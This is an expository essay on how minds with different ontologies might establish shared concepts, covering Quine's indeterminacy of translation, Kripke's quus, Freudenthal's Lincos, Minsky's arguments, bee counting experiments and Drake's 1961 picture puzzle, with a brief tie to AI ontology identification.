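# Finding shared concepts with a mind that may divide up the world differently

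## The problem and the assumptions it has rested on

People with no common language can usually work one out because they share surroundings and can point at things. This is harder for two minds that don't share surroundings, and harder still if they divide the world into different things. Suppose a radio telescope picks up two pulses, a buzz, three pulses, a click and then five pulses. The astronomers and the sender share only these signals. The buzz may mean "plus" and the click "equals", or both may simply separate items in a list of the first three prime numbers. A second message of three pulses, a buzz, four pulses, a click and seven pulses would rule out the list of primes. But the click could still mean either "equals" or "is no greater than", since both messages are true under either reading.

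Designers of messages for extraterrestrials have worked on this problem since at least 1960, when the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language built up from arithmetic. In *How to speak to extraterrestrials?*, Dasinieres (2024) interviewed the linguist Frédéric Landragin, who said the main obstacle is a lack of shared ground. Nobody knows how to send the verb "walk", for example, because sender and receiver cannot see each other. In the film *Arrival*, a linguist solves this by having a colleague walk up and down while she writes "Ian is walking" on a board. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face a version of the same problem when they try to get a machine to pursue something people care about or to report what it knows.

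An ontology is the set of things, properties and categories a mind uses to model the world. Most people's include rabbits, weights and Tuesdays. Observables are the data both parties can see, such as a camera image or a radio pulse. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain the observables but does not observe directly. For example, a doctor sees spots and a high thermometer reading, and explains both by measles. Ostension is teaching a word by showing an instance of what it names, as when a parent points at a dog and says "dog". Two parties can have the same observables and explain them by different latent variables. Ostension may then go wrong, because pointing only indicates part of what both can see, and the learner has to infer what the word names.

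### The linguist and the rabbit

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*. He imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people no outsider has met. The linguist can observe only what reaches a speaker's senses and what the speaker does. A rabbit runs by, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

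The linguist cannot test the guess by listening alone. Suppose three of the speaker's words mean "animal", "white" and "rabbit". The speaker volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist never learns that the word for "animal" would also have fitted the rabbit. The linguist therefore has to ask "Gavagai?" in one situation after another and note whether the speaker agrees. This requires knowing the words for yes and no, which Quine suggested finding by repeating the speaker's own statements back and seeing which response this regularly draws. Quine called the result the stimulus meaning of the sentence, which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent, paired with those that would prompt dissent. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same sights prompt a yes from the speaker and from the linguist.

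Even if the linguist succeeds completely at this, so that the sentences match, the words may not. "Gavagai" may apply to rabbits, to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life, or to undetached rabbit parts, such as an ear that is still on its rabbit. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are a rabbit stage and any number of rabbit parts, so the speaker will say yes on the same occasions whichever of these the word applies to. Quine added some stranger candidates, including the single scattered object that consists of all the world's rabbits. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at any of these is also pointing at the others.

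The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes would suggest that the word means a whole rabbit. But the question uses the speaker's phrase for "is the same as". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine answered that this phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", in which case a yes fits rabbit parts equally well. He thought words for sameness, plurals and articles are interdependent, so a translator who changes one can adjust the others to compensate. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor both tried to build a stronger objection along these lines, and Christopher Hookway replied that a further adjustment is always available. The dispute continued in 2008, when Williams's *Gavagai again* returned to the proposed counterexamples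 and the patches to them.

Quine's conclusion is called the indeterminacy of translation. Rival translation manuals can fit everything that speakers are disposed to say and still contradict each other, and he held that no hidden fact makes one of them correct. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never singles out one theory of anything, yet we still accept that there are facts about tables. Quine replied that a physical theory, once accepted, fixes the facts about tables, whereas two translators who accept the same physics can still credit one speaker with different theories of the world. This reply depends heavily on his premise that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about observable behaviour. Someone who thinks that what happens inside a speaker's head is also relevant has less reason to accept the reply.

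Quine did exempt negation, "and" and "or". A construction expresses negation if it turns short sentences that a speaker accepts into ones the speaker rejects, and vice versa. "And" and "or" have similar tests, and Quine thought a translator could ask for no more. He did not exempt "all", plural endings or the "is" of identity, because their use depends on which objects the words are true of. This matters to anyone who plans to begin with arithmetic, because two parties can't count rabbits together unless they agree on what one rabbit is. Counting pulses may require less agreement, but they must still divide the signal at the same places.

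### Charity, natural properties and children

Quine remarked that a linguist who takes "Gavagai" to refer to whole rabbits assumes that the speaker is similar enough to the linguist to have a short word for them. His student Donald Davidson turned this kind of assumption into a method, known as the principle of charity. Which sentences a person holds true depends on both what the words mean and what the person believes, and an interpreter at first knows neither. Davidson's interpreter starts by holding belief fixed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Donald Davidson* explains that this requires assuming that the speaker reasons logically and believes roughly what the interpreter would believe in the same position. When a rabbit is in plain view, the speaker presumably believes that a rabbit is there, and "Gavagai" is presumably true when one is.

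Charity allows more than one interpretation of a speaker, as Davidson accepted. In one of his examples, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" stays true. In another, someone calls emeralds blue, and the interpreter may decide either that the speaker means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that the speaker means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which, and he found this no more worrying than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The comparison fits the Rome example better than the emerald one, because anyone who knows both scales can convert a temperature, whereas the two readings of the emerald speaker differ on whether the speaker made a mistake.

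Charity is also easier to justify when the interpreter and the speaker are alike. A human linguist has good reason to think that another human notices rabbits. It is less clear that a being with unknown senses and history believes what a person would believe in its position. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Conceptual schemes*, Davidson argued that no one could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own. An interpreter who can't make any sense of a creature's noises has no grounds for calling them language. That argument is weaker when applied to a machine that accurately forecasts what a camera will show, because the forecasts are grounds for thinking it has a model of the world, whether or not anyone can translate the model.

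The American philosopher David Lewis thought that what a word means depends partly on the nature of the things it could refer to. On his view, any set of things yields a property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* notes, so a word has an absurd number of candidate meanings. But Lewis (1983) held in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that some properties are more natural than others, and that the more natural ones are more eligible to be meant. One of his examples is a cat called Bruce, with a cat-shaped chunk of miscellaneous matter always a few steps behind. Density and chemical composition change abruptly at Bruce's boundary but not at the chunk's, so Bruce is a much better candidate for reference. On the same grounds, "rabbit" is a better candidate meaning than "undetached rabbit part".

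Lewis wanted such a constraint because he could show how little behaviour alone settles about what a person believes and wants. Take two possible worlds in which a person has the same evidence and does the same things. In the first, everything out of the person's sight is pleasant, and in the second it is horrible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interpreter gives the person a probability of 0.09 for the pleasant world and 0.01 for the horrible one, and values of 10 and −10. The total probability is 0.10 and the average value is (0.09 × 10 − 0.01 × 10) / 0.10 = 8. Swapping both the probabilities and the values leaves the total and the average unchanged. Only those two figures affect what the person will choose to do, so both interpretations fit the behaviour equally well, even though the swapped one implies that the person expects hidden horrors and likes them. Lewis ruled out such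 interpretations by charity, which he thought could exclude them only with a prior distinction between natural and unnatural properties.

Lewis's account relies heavily on naturalness but explains little about it. He treated it as a primitive fact that some classes of things are perfectly natural, and his clearest examples, such as unit charge, come from physics. Rabbits form a much less natural class, so he needed degrees of naturalness and a trade-off between naturalness and fit. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* proposes ways to modify his theories, including the one about reference, so that they avoid perfectly natural properties. Lewis's account also doesn't predict how a particular stranger will interpret a particular signal. He was explaining what it is for a thought to have content at all, and he denied making a psychological claim that minds happen to favour natural properties.

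Children seem to offer better evidence on that. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and infer that children must do nearly all the work of identifying possible meanings before they hear the word. For example, there are 2²⁰ ways, just over a million, to divide twenty objects in a room into those a word applies to and those it does not. Each object a parent labels halves the number of possible groupings. After three labels 131,072 remain, so a child who gets the word right can hardly have given them all equal consideration.

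Wentworth and Lorell make the point about babies in passing and cite no study for it. Even if they are right, a child and a parent have the same kind of eyes and brain, so their agreement is a poor guide to what happens between minds that do not. Their agreement also does not answer Quine's objection, since a child who silently took "rabbit" to name rabbit stages would pass every test a parent is likely to set.

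### Finite examples and the quus function

In the rabbit case the rival translations agree on every occasion, so a linguist who picks the wrong one may never be disappointed. Saul Kripke, in a book on Wittgenstein that came out in 1982, described a difficulty with more practical bite, in which two readings agree on every example so far and then part. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets it out. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and now has to work out 68 + 57. The answer is 125. A sceptic asks how this person knows that "+" meant plus all along and not another function, quus. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, writes quus with a circled plus sign:

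x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

The astronomers with their pulses face the same problem. The message "two, buzz, three, click, five" fits both plus and quus, as does every further message until the numbers reach 57. A sender who gives examples up to a thousand rules out this quus, but not a similar function that differs from plus starting at a thousand and one. The problem also affects ordinary words. Kripke's invented word "tabair" means a table anywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, where it means a chair. Most people have never thought about furniture under the Eiffel Tower, and their past use of "table" fits both words.

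One reply is that the person was disposed to say 125, and would have said it if asked. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that their dispositions are finite while addition covers infinitely many cases. Henry Jackman, writing in Verheggen's volume, thinks the reply can work if it concerns a speaker's whole pattern of use rather than one word at a time. James Shaw, in the same volume, argues that people mean addition because it is the most regular continuation of the good answers they have already given. Lewis had made a similar argument. He held that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction", so a person has to do something special to intend it, and otherwise "Addition can win by default". Kripke himself conceded that no fact of the kind the sceptic wants exists, and explained talk of meaning by the conditions under which people may assert things. Forty years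 on, Verheggen judged the issues as unresolved as when Kripke introduced them.

Lewis and Shaw explain why a human doing a calculation meant plus. Their answers help with communication between strangers only if both sides share a standard for what counts as carrying on in the same way. A receiver on another planet will reach plus from the same examples if its standard matches the one on Earth.

### A machine in place of the alien

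A trained machine raises both difficulties. A neural network that has learned to predict camera images fits its training examples, but those examples don't determine what it will do on other inputs, just as sums of numbers under 57 don't determine the answer to 68 + 57. The network may also make the same predictions as a person while using quite different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell trace to Quine this possibility that models can agree on every testable prediction and differ radically inside. It is the obstacle in ontology identification, which means finding what in a machine's model of the world corresponds to a human concept, and in eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a machine to report what it knows, including what its trainers cannot check. But engineers have advantages over astronomers. They can read every number in the machine and rerun it as often as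 they like with one detail of the input changed, whereas astronomers would wait a very long time for a reply from another star, if one came at all. Engineers also choose the training data, so they can include sums with numbers above 57 if they are worried about quus.

Quine wrote that "to look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible", because he wanted to study the usage that a community teaches and checks, not one speaker's private wiring. Engineers do want to know about a machine's internal workings, but reading them might not settle what the machine means. Lewis allowed an interpreter all the physical facts about a speaker, and still thought that whatever is written in a person's brain can be misread as an instruction to quadd rather than add.

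### Six assumptions

People who have tried to communicate with minds that may divide up the world differently, whether aliens or machines, have mostly relied on one or more of the following assumptions about what those minds will share with them.

1. Number: any technical mind, meaning one that could build something like a radio telescope, counts and draws inferences as people do. Landragin starts from here when he calls mathematics the most universal language available. He describes a 20-page message that runs from numbers through primes, addition and multiplication to equality and truth, and then puts questions such as "What is your planet's mass?"

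2. Physics: because there is one world, minds that study it arrive at the same basic kinds, such as hydrogen or electric charge. A sender can then use those kinds as common reference points, for instance to fix a unit of length.

3. Pictures: a receiver will see a picture as a picture, and take lines on a flat surface for the thing they resemble. The drawing on the metal plaques aboard the Pioneer 10 and 11 probes, which NASA launched in 1972 and 1973, depends on it. Landragin makes a similar point about recordings, which presuppose that aliens can hear what human ears hear.

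4. Examples: given a few instances, another mind will extend them to new cases as people would. It will answer 125 after a course of sums below 57, and will call the table under the Eiffel Tower a table.

5. Checkable goals: a party can recognise success at a task without shared words. A traveller who wants coffee, and knows none of the local language, can tell when a cup of it has arrived and which gestures brought it closer.

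6. Convergence: minds that learn to predict the same world form the same concepts in doing so. It covers rabbits and tables as well as the basic kinds of physics, and asks nothing of the other mind except that it predict well. Wentworth and Lorell think that concepts do converge by default, at least to a large extent, but that nobody has had the mathematics to guarantee it.

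## Lincos: a language built up from arithmetic

Lincos, short for *lingua cosmica*, relies at first almost entirely on the assumption that the receiver understands numbers. In his 1960 book, Freudenthal, a professor of mathematics at Utrecht, laid it out as a programme of radio broadcasts that would begin with pulses and end with a description of human beings and the Solar System. The receiver would have no dictionary and could not ask questions, so each new word had to appear among words taught in earlier broadcasts. Freudenthal finished four chapters, on mathematics, time, behaviour and space, but a second volume, on matter, the Earth and life, never appeared.

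Earlier inventors of universal languages usually began by classifying the world. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal’s Lincos, Part I* (2026) gives the example of John Wilkins, whose word for a cat in 1668 was "zipi". "Zi" stood for beasts, "p" for the fourth kind of beast, the rapacious and cat-like, and "i" for the fourth animal of that kind. Nobody could read the word without Wilkins's tables, which put bears with the cats and armadillos with the dogs. Freudenthal took his grammar from symbolic logic, which the mathematician Giuseppe Peano had hoped to extend to every science, and added vocabulary by example instead of classifying things in advance.

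### From pulses to questions

*Towards a Cosmic Language* (Freudenthal, 1980) describes a false start much like the astronomers' puzzle with the buzz and the click. Suppose the sender transmits four dots, the unknown word POF, two dots, the unknown word RIK and six dots, meaning "4 plus 2 equals 6". The receiver could instead take POF to mean "equals" and RIK to mean "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". That is also true. Freudenthal's remedy was to begin with sentences that contain only one unknown word.

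The book therefore opens with comparisons. Bassi (1992), in *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, reproduces its first lines, in which each dot is a pulse and each other symbol stands for a radio signal that the receiver has never met:

· · · · · > · · ·

· · · < · · · · ·

· · · · = · · · ·

· · · · + · · = · · · · · ·

A receiver that can count needs no explanation of the pulses, because five pulses are an instance of five. It must also recognize that pauses separate items and that longer pauses mark larger divisions. Freudenthal considered pauses self-explanatory. Bassi lists them among the things the receiver must understand by intuition, because a broadcast would have to use punctuation to teach it.

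Having one unknown word per sentence makes guessing easier, but several guesses can still fit. The first line fits "is greater than", "is at least" and "is different from". The receiver can rule out "is different from" only by noticing that the smaller number never comes first, and "is at least" only by noticing that the two numbers are never equal. Every sentence at this stage is true, so the receiver has to infer what a word excludes from which sentences the sender never transmits.

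Lincos can also give only a limited number of examples. In *Communication Against Logical Form*, Latronico (2008) points out that a few sentences using "=" with the numbers one to five do not formally license its use with six, which is the quus problem again. Latronico thinks a receiver gets past it by asking what the sender was trying to convey, and so by treating the signal as the work of someone who wants to be understood. Lincos therefore relies on the assumption about examples right from its first page.

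Dots soon become clumsy, so Freudenthal introduced binary numerals by setting them equal to rows of dots: one dot is 1, two are 10, three are 11, four are 100 and thirteen are 1101. He avoided decimal numerals because aliens may not have ten fingers. To introduce variables, the sender transmits several true comparisons that differ in only one number. In Bassi's decimal version, these are 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, 4 + 13 > 2 + 13 and 4 + 1 > 2 + 1. Then a new signal, written "a", replaces that number on both sides, giving 4 + a > 2 + a.

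The receiver should conclude that "a" stands for any number. A receiver who instead took "a" to name one particular number, not yet introduced, would find the last comparison just as true and would need later formulas to correct the mistake. Freudenthal then used repeating fractions to teach "and so on", a term he called the key to all mathematics. One third in binary is 0.010101 and so on for ever, and the receiver must see that a short string of digits stands for an endless one.

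A question in Lincos is a request for an unknown. For example, "?x x + 2 = 7" asks for the x that makes the equation true, and the text gives the answer, x = 5. Latronico found a gap here too. Freudenthal wants the answer to "what does 1 + 10 equal?" to be 11 and not "1 + 10", but the receiver has learned that equal expressions can be swapped. People prefer 11 because they ask such questions to find something out. Freudenthal had not stated that preference by this point in the broadcast and could not yet show an actor rejecting a bad answer, so he gave only good answers and hoped the receiver would see what they had in common.

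### Clock time and a play about sums

To teach duration, the sender transmits messages such as "Dur —— = Sec 3", in which Dur and Sec are new words and the number follows a long dash. After many dashes of different lengths, the receiver should notice that the number is always proportional to the length, and infer that Sec is a unit of time. A clock then ticks in the background for the rest of the programme. The sender can make a noise between two ticks and afterwards transmit the two times, a new word and a copy of the noise, so that the new word comes to mean "happened". The receiver must be able to measure time and recognise the second noise as a quotation of the first.

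The chapter on behaviour is written like a radio play. Freudenthal had no words for bodies or movement, so his characters could only talk, and only about mathematics. In one scene, Ha asks Hb for the x such that 2x = 5. Hb answers 5/2, and Ha replies "Ben", which is intended to mean "good". The receiver has to realise that the signals now come from invented speakers addressing each other, and follow the conversation as an audience would. Freudenthal supplied many such scenes, some of them only to show that Ha is speaking to Hb.

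A recipient could easily mistake "Ben" for "true", which Lincos has already taught. To separate them, Ha asks for the x such that 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies "Mal", or "bad". Hb tries 1/4, and Ha again replies "Mal". Then Hb says 5/2, and Ha replies "Ben". The first answer was correct, and Ha objected only because Hb had not reduced the fraction to its lowest terms. "Mal" therefore covers both false answers and true ones that Ha finds badly put.

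A human reader who has been to school recognises this at once, but it is harder to say what an alien would make of it. Latronico notes that later scenes also apply "Mal" to obscure answers and to remarks nobody asked for, and argues that the only thing these offences share is that they break what the philosopher Paul Grice later called conversational maxims, the unspoken rules that a speaker should be truthful, clear, brief and relevant. A receiver whose conversations follow other rules would see a list of unrelated cases, which it could memorise but would have no good way to extend.

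The alien needs even more goodwill to learn the word for "perceive". Freudenthal first teaches "know" through scenes in which an actor knows something after hearing it from somebody else. In a later scene there is a noise, and Hb can report what it was. Ha asks whether anybody told Hb, and Hb says no. When Ha asks how Hb knew, Hb answers with the new word, "Ani". A computer that had taken the earlier scenes as a definition of knowing would conclude that Hb had contradicted them. A human learner assumes that the sender is talking sense, and widens the meaning of "know" to include a second way of coming to know things. This assumption is Davidson's principle of charity, and Freudenthal needs the alien to apply it to him. Latronico adds that it makes sense for one actor to perceive an event that another misses only if the two are in different places, and Lincos does not introduce places until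 the next chapter.

Lincos defines the distance between two actors by how long a message takes to travel between them. Freudenthal then relied on shared physics as much as on shared numbers. He fixed the unit of length with a formula for the wavelengths that hydrogen emits, and the unit of mass with Newton's law of gravitation, which he expected the receiver to compare with "the law of his own Newton".

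Latronico concludes that Lincos teaches no new concepts and is "a mere vocabulary", a set of names for things the receiver already understands. Freudenthal might not have minded much, because he had assumed from the start that his receivers had mental faculties like ours. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (2026) contrasts the alien, who knows the mathematics but not the language, with schoolchildren, who are in the opposite position. This is a reasonable defence of the first two chapters, but it works less well for the third, because a civilisation could know a great deal of mathematics and still see no reason to prefer 5/2 to 10/4.

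### Brouwer's influence

Lincos introduces only number and time by direct example. The second Shells and Pebbles essay traces this choice to intuitionism, the school of mathematics founded by L. E. J. Brouwer, with whom Freudenthal had worked closely. Brouwer held that the mind constructs mathematics, beginning with the experience of time. In his account, one sensation gives way to another, and the mind retains the first alongside the second. The mind arrives at the natural numbers by repeating this pairing and disregarding what the sensations were. A pulse followed by silence and another pulse imitates that process fairly closely.

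The evidence for Brouwer's influence is circumstantial. Freudenthal's book never mentions him, but Brouwer helped to edit the series it appeared in, and in 1972 Freudenthal acknowledged Brouwer's influence on his ideas about teaching mathematics. The essay expresses doubt that the limits of radio explain the choice. But pulses and durations are the easiest things to exhibit with a radio transmitter, whether or not the designer has heard of Brouwer. *The Cosmic Language* (Lentink, 2025) concludes that Freudenthal was pursuing goals in mathematics education and formal linguistics as well as in contact with aliens.

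If Brouwer was right, any mind that experiences one moment after another has what it needs for counting. But he thought that a speaker who prompts a listener to build a mental construction has no guarantee that it matches the speaker's own. People can also agree on sums and still disagree about logic. Brouwer and other mathematicians would agree that 2 + 3 = 5, but he did not accept the general principle, which most of them take for granted, that every statement is either true or false.

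### Minsky's search through the simplest programs

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued for shared arithmetic without relying on how anyone experiences time. His essay *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), dedicated to Freudenthal's memory, describes an attempt to examine every possible computer program, starting with the shortest. He and his student Daniel Bobrow got through the first few thousand Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. A few did something interesting, and all of those were counting, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer.

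Minsky concluded that any process that searches through simple procedures, including evolution, will find counting early. It won't find anything similar to counting, but not identical, until it reaches far more complicated procedures. He called this the sparseness principle. Trying to change arithmetic slightly illustrates it. Without the number 4, 2 + 2 has to be called something else, perhaps 5, and once the other sums are corrected to match, only the names have changed. Treating 139 and 145 as the same number makes 6 equal to 0, so that 4 + 5 = 3, and the resulting arithmetic is no use for keeping count of things.

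One of Minsky's examples is weaker than he thought. As a schoolboy he spent days searching for an arithmetic with three signs instead of plus and minus, and decided that none exists. But one can be built from three units that point 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, and multiply by adding their angles. The resulting numbers, called the Eisenstein integers, obey the usual rules for addition and multiplication. Minsky could fairly answer that they are more complicated than ordinary numbers, because they lie on a flat grid instead of a line and so are no longer in order of size. His principle would then still hold, but applying it requires a judgement about what counts as similar, and he admitted that he could not make that notion precise.

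The result may also depend on which kind of simple program one searches. Turing machines are one way of writing such programs, and a program that is short in one notation can be long in another. Wolfram's *Showing Off to the Universe* discusses cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. These can produce elaborate patterns, and plenty of physical systems produce similar ones. So a searcher who began with cellular automata might find many interesting things besides counting. Nobody knows which kind of simple program would arise first through evolution on another planet.

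Minsky called his arguments very weak, and thought they might apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution. But he had a hunch that sparseness would support all of Lincos, including the scenes between Ha and Hb. His experiment gives little reason to think so, because it found machines that add one, which is far simpler than disapproving of an unreduced fraction.

*Surmising Cognitive Universals for Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Narens, 1997) describes a formal system that can do any particular sum but cannot express the concept of a whole number. The system deals with the real numbers, which include all fractions and numbers such as π, and its symbols are 0, 1, addition, multiplication, "less than" and the usual words of logic. It can express 2 as 1 + 1 and 3 as (1 + 1) + 1, and it can prove that 2 × 3 = 6, along with every other true sum, product or comparison of particular whole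 numbers. But no formula in the system picks out exactly the whole numbers. It therefore cannot express the general concept of a prime number either, since primes are defined in terms of whole numbers.

Narens granted that advanced technology requires particular sums, but saw no reason why it should require more. He warned against relying on primes or binary expansions as common ground. People looking at his system easily form the general idea of a whole number by noticing that they could keep writing "+ 1" for ever. Narens suggested that this comes from a human ability to reflect on grammar, which may have evolved because it helped adults learn foreign languages. The suggestion is speculative, and a civilisation that writes down its calculations might well notice the same pattern. Still, Lincos could fail at "and so on", which requires the general idea, whereas rows of dots and comparisons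 require only particular numbers. Vakoch (2015), in *Communicating with the other*, also worried that Freudenthal introduced ideas related to infinity too early, since a misunderstanding there could make everything after it unintelligible. Vakoch proposed using three-dimensional space and motion as the foundation for talking about human behaviour.

### Number in small brains

Animals provide some evidence about real minds. According to *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, Otto Koehler and his students trained pigeons in the 1940s to peck at a cluster of three seeds and ignore a cluster of two. They also taught jackdaws to find hidden food by matching patterns with the same number of dots. Honeybees are a harder test because a bee's brain has fewer than a million neurons and is built very differently from a bird's or a person's.

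Bees do surprisingly well at simple number tasks. *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn* reports that bees shown an array of elements with a symbolic cue for either "add one" or "subtract one" learned to apply the right rule. It does not claim that bees can add larger numbers or multiply. Other bees, trained to choose the smaller of two small numbers, treated an empty display as smaller than one or two items, without any training on empty displays. *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects* (Pahl, Si and Zhang, 2013) reviews the main experiments and reports that bees could transfer what they had learned to new objects and new numbers. Across quite different methods, though, the insects failed to tell apart quantities greater than four.

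It is less certain that the bees were using number. Three dots usually differ from two in other ways, such as total area or how crowded they look. In *Does quantity matter to a stingless bee?*, Eckert, Bohn and Spaethe (2021) distinguish numerical cognition, which deals with separate items, from the perception of continuous quantities such as length and density. In *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021) argued that bees can pass tests designed to measure number without using number.

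Even a bee that does respond to the number of items may need only a simple circuit to do so. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) fed a model circuit the visual input that a bee receives as it flies past the items in a display. Four model neurons could reliably estimate the number of items. The bee's flight makes the task much simpler by turning a complicated scene into a sequence of items, and Vasas and Chittka suggested that bees may not form concepts such as "more", "less" or "zero". In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, an artificial neural network that imitates the visual pathway developed units that responded to an empty display as a quantity, after exposure to images but before any training on number.

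These results support Minsky's view that counting takes little machinery. Skorupski, MaBouDi and colleagues (2018), in *Counting insects*, likewise conclude that very small neural circuits can count, though they regard it as an open question how bees pick up numerical information. But the results give little support to the later parts of Lincos. A bee that fails above four has given no sign of grasping "and so on", and a four-neuron circuit can pass a counting test without having a general idea of number, much as Narens's system can do sums without one. Bees and people also evolved on the same planet, among the same sorts of countable things. A creature that lives in a world of fluids and gradients might benefit less from counting.

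### Whether aliens would use the same mathematics

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher doubted that intelligence leads to a science like the human one. In *Extraterrestrial Science*, which appeared in the same 1985 book as Minsky's essay, he described science as a transaction between nature and the beings who study it. Even if nature is the same everywhere, the inquirers' bodies, senses and societies affect what they ask and how they frame the answers. He thought alien science might be as inaccessible to people as the human science of the remote future. More recently, Daniel Whiteson and Andy Warner asked in *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* whether a technologically advanced species has to do science at all. They have also extended the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations that could communicate. According to Physics World, one of their new terms is the probability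 that aliens ask scientific questions that mean something to people.

Rescher's argument is a bigger problem for the later chapters of Lincos than for the early ones. A receiver that has studied light without singling out hydrogen would not recognise Freudenthal's formula for hydrogen's wavelengths, so it could not use the formula to work out the unit of length. It could still recognise that three pulses are fewer than five. Rescher may also ask for more agreement than Lincos needs, because a sender only needs to share one law with the receiver to fix a unit.

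Boudewijn de Bruin (2001) applied a similar doubt to arithmetic in *Wittgenstein's Philosophy of Mathematics and the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*. He accepted that mathematical statements are true everywhere, but denied that this makes them useful everywhere. On Wittgenstein's view, mathematics grows out of human activities such as sharing out nuts or dividing land, and beings with different lives might never develop it. Wittgenstein imagined people who price timber by the area a pile covers rather than its volume, so that spreading out the same logs would raise the price. De Bruin admitted that it is hard to describe the rest of such a society convincingly. The wood sellers also measure, multiply and presumably count their money, so the example more clearly shows a different use of arithmetic than a different kind of arithmetic.

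De Bruin had another objection, which applies to any message that contains its own instructions. The receiver needs a key to the message, then needs to know that the key is a key, which seems to require another key, and so on without end. Freudenthal assumed that the receiver would recognise the signals as language and try to decode them. This doesn't solve the problem, but the regress shows only that no message can guarantee its own interpretation, and children and codebreakers work out meanings without such a guarantee.

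People who design interstellar messages have a good reply to the claim that aliens might not use mathematics. Whyte's *Mathematical SETIbacks* credits it to Jill Tarter, a longtime director at the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from extraterrestrials. A radio message reaches only those who have something like a radio telescope. There may be planets of poets or intelligent whales, but the sender can ignore them because they will not pick up the signal. Anyone who has built the telescope has presumably measured lengths, compared frequencies and calculated the shape of a dish. Narens complained that such arguments often amount to saying that one can't imagine an alternative, but he too was willing to grant that the builders could do particular sums and comparisons. Those abilities cover the opening pages of Lincos fairly well, but they do not obviously extend to the theory of numbers.

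Whyte illustrates this last point with a message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo radio telescope in 1974. It consists of 1,679 binary characters, and 1,679 is the product of the primes 23 and 73. The receiver is meant to notice this and arrange the characters in 73 rows of 23, which produces a picture. Whyte argues that the concept of a prime number could have developed differently than it did on Earth, so aliens might have a concept worth calling "prime number" and still fail to decode the message. A patient receiver might avoid this difficulty by trying every row length from one upwards. It would reach 23 without knowing anything about primes, although it would still have to recognise the result as a picture.

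## Test messages given to human readers

A few designers of messages for aliens have tested them on people. A reader can succeed or fail at three things: finding the format (how the signals fit together), recognising what the message depicts, and knowing what the sender meant by it. For example, someone who reassembles a torn photograph has found its format. They may then recognise a man holding up one hand, but not know whether he is greeting somebody or telling them to stop.

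### Drake's picture puzzle

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake held a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Afterwards he posted a string of 551 zeros and ones to the nine other people who had attended. According to BBC Science Focus' *Alien contact*, he called it "a hypothetical message received from outer space" in his covering note and asked what it meant. The number 551 is the product of two primes, 19 and 29, so Drake hoped readers would arrange the digits in a grid of that size. Arranged this way, the digits form a picture, which Scientific American's *The Arecibo Message, Earth’s First Interstellar Transmission, Turns 50* describes as including a human, the solar system, and atoms of carbon and oxygen.

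Finding the grid takes patience but little mathematics. Either number can be the width, the lines can run left to right or right to left, they can stack upwards or downwards, and the ones can be black or white. That makes sixteen pictures, which a determined reader could draw in an afternoon. Recognising a carbon atom in a handful of dots is harder than finding the grid.

Only one of the nine replied. Bernard Oliver, an engineer who directed Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, sent back a string of digits that formed a martini glass with an olive in it. Scientific American's article, by Drake's daughter Nadia, credits him with decoding the puzzle, whereas BBC Science Focus reports that he failed to interpret even its simple numbering scheme. Both accounts can be right if "decoding" means finding the grid, which is all the martini glass proves. It is unclear how hard the other eight tried.

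Drake later sent the puzzle to several Nobel laureates, and none of them got it right. One physicist looked for a kind of order familiar to physicists and took the digits for a close approximation of the quantum numbers that describe the electrons in an iron atom. Drake then submitted the puzzle to a magazine for amateur codebreakers, and an electrical engineer in Brooklyn sent him most of the solution.

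Some accounts, including the one on daviddarling.info, say the puzzle had 1,271 digits on a grid of 31 by 41. Those numbers belong to a different picture, which Oliver composed himself. The cryptologist Lambros Callimahos attributed that picture to him in *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1965) and printed all 1,271 digits. Time's *Hello, Earth, Do You Read Me?* also describes Oliver's message as his own work, based on Drake's idea.

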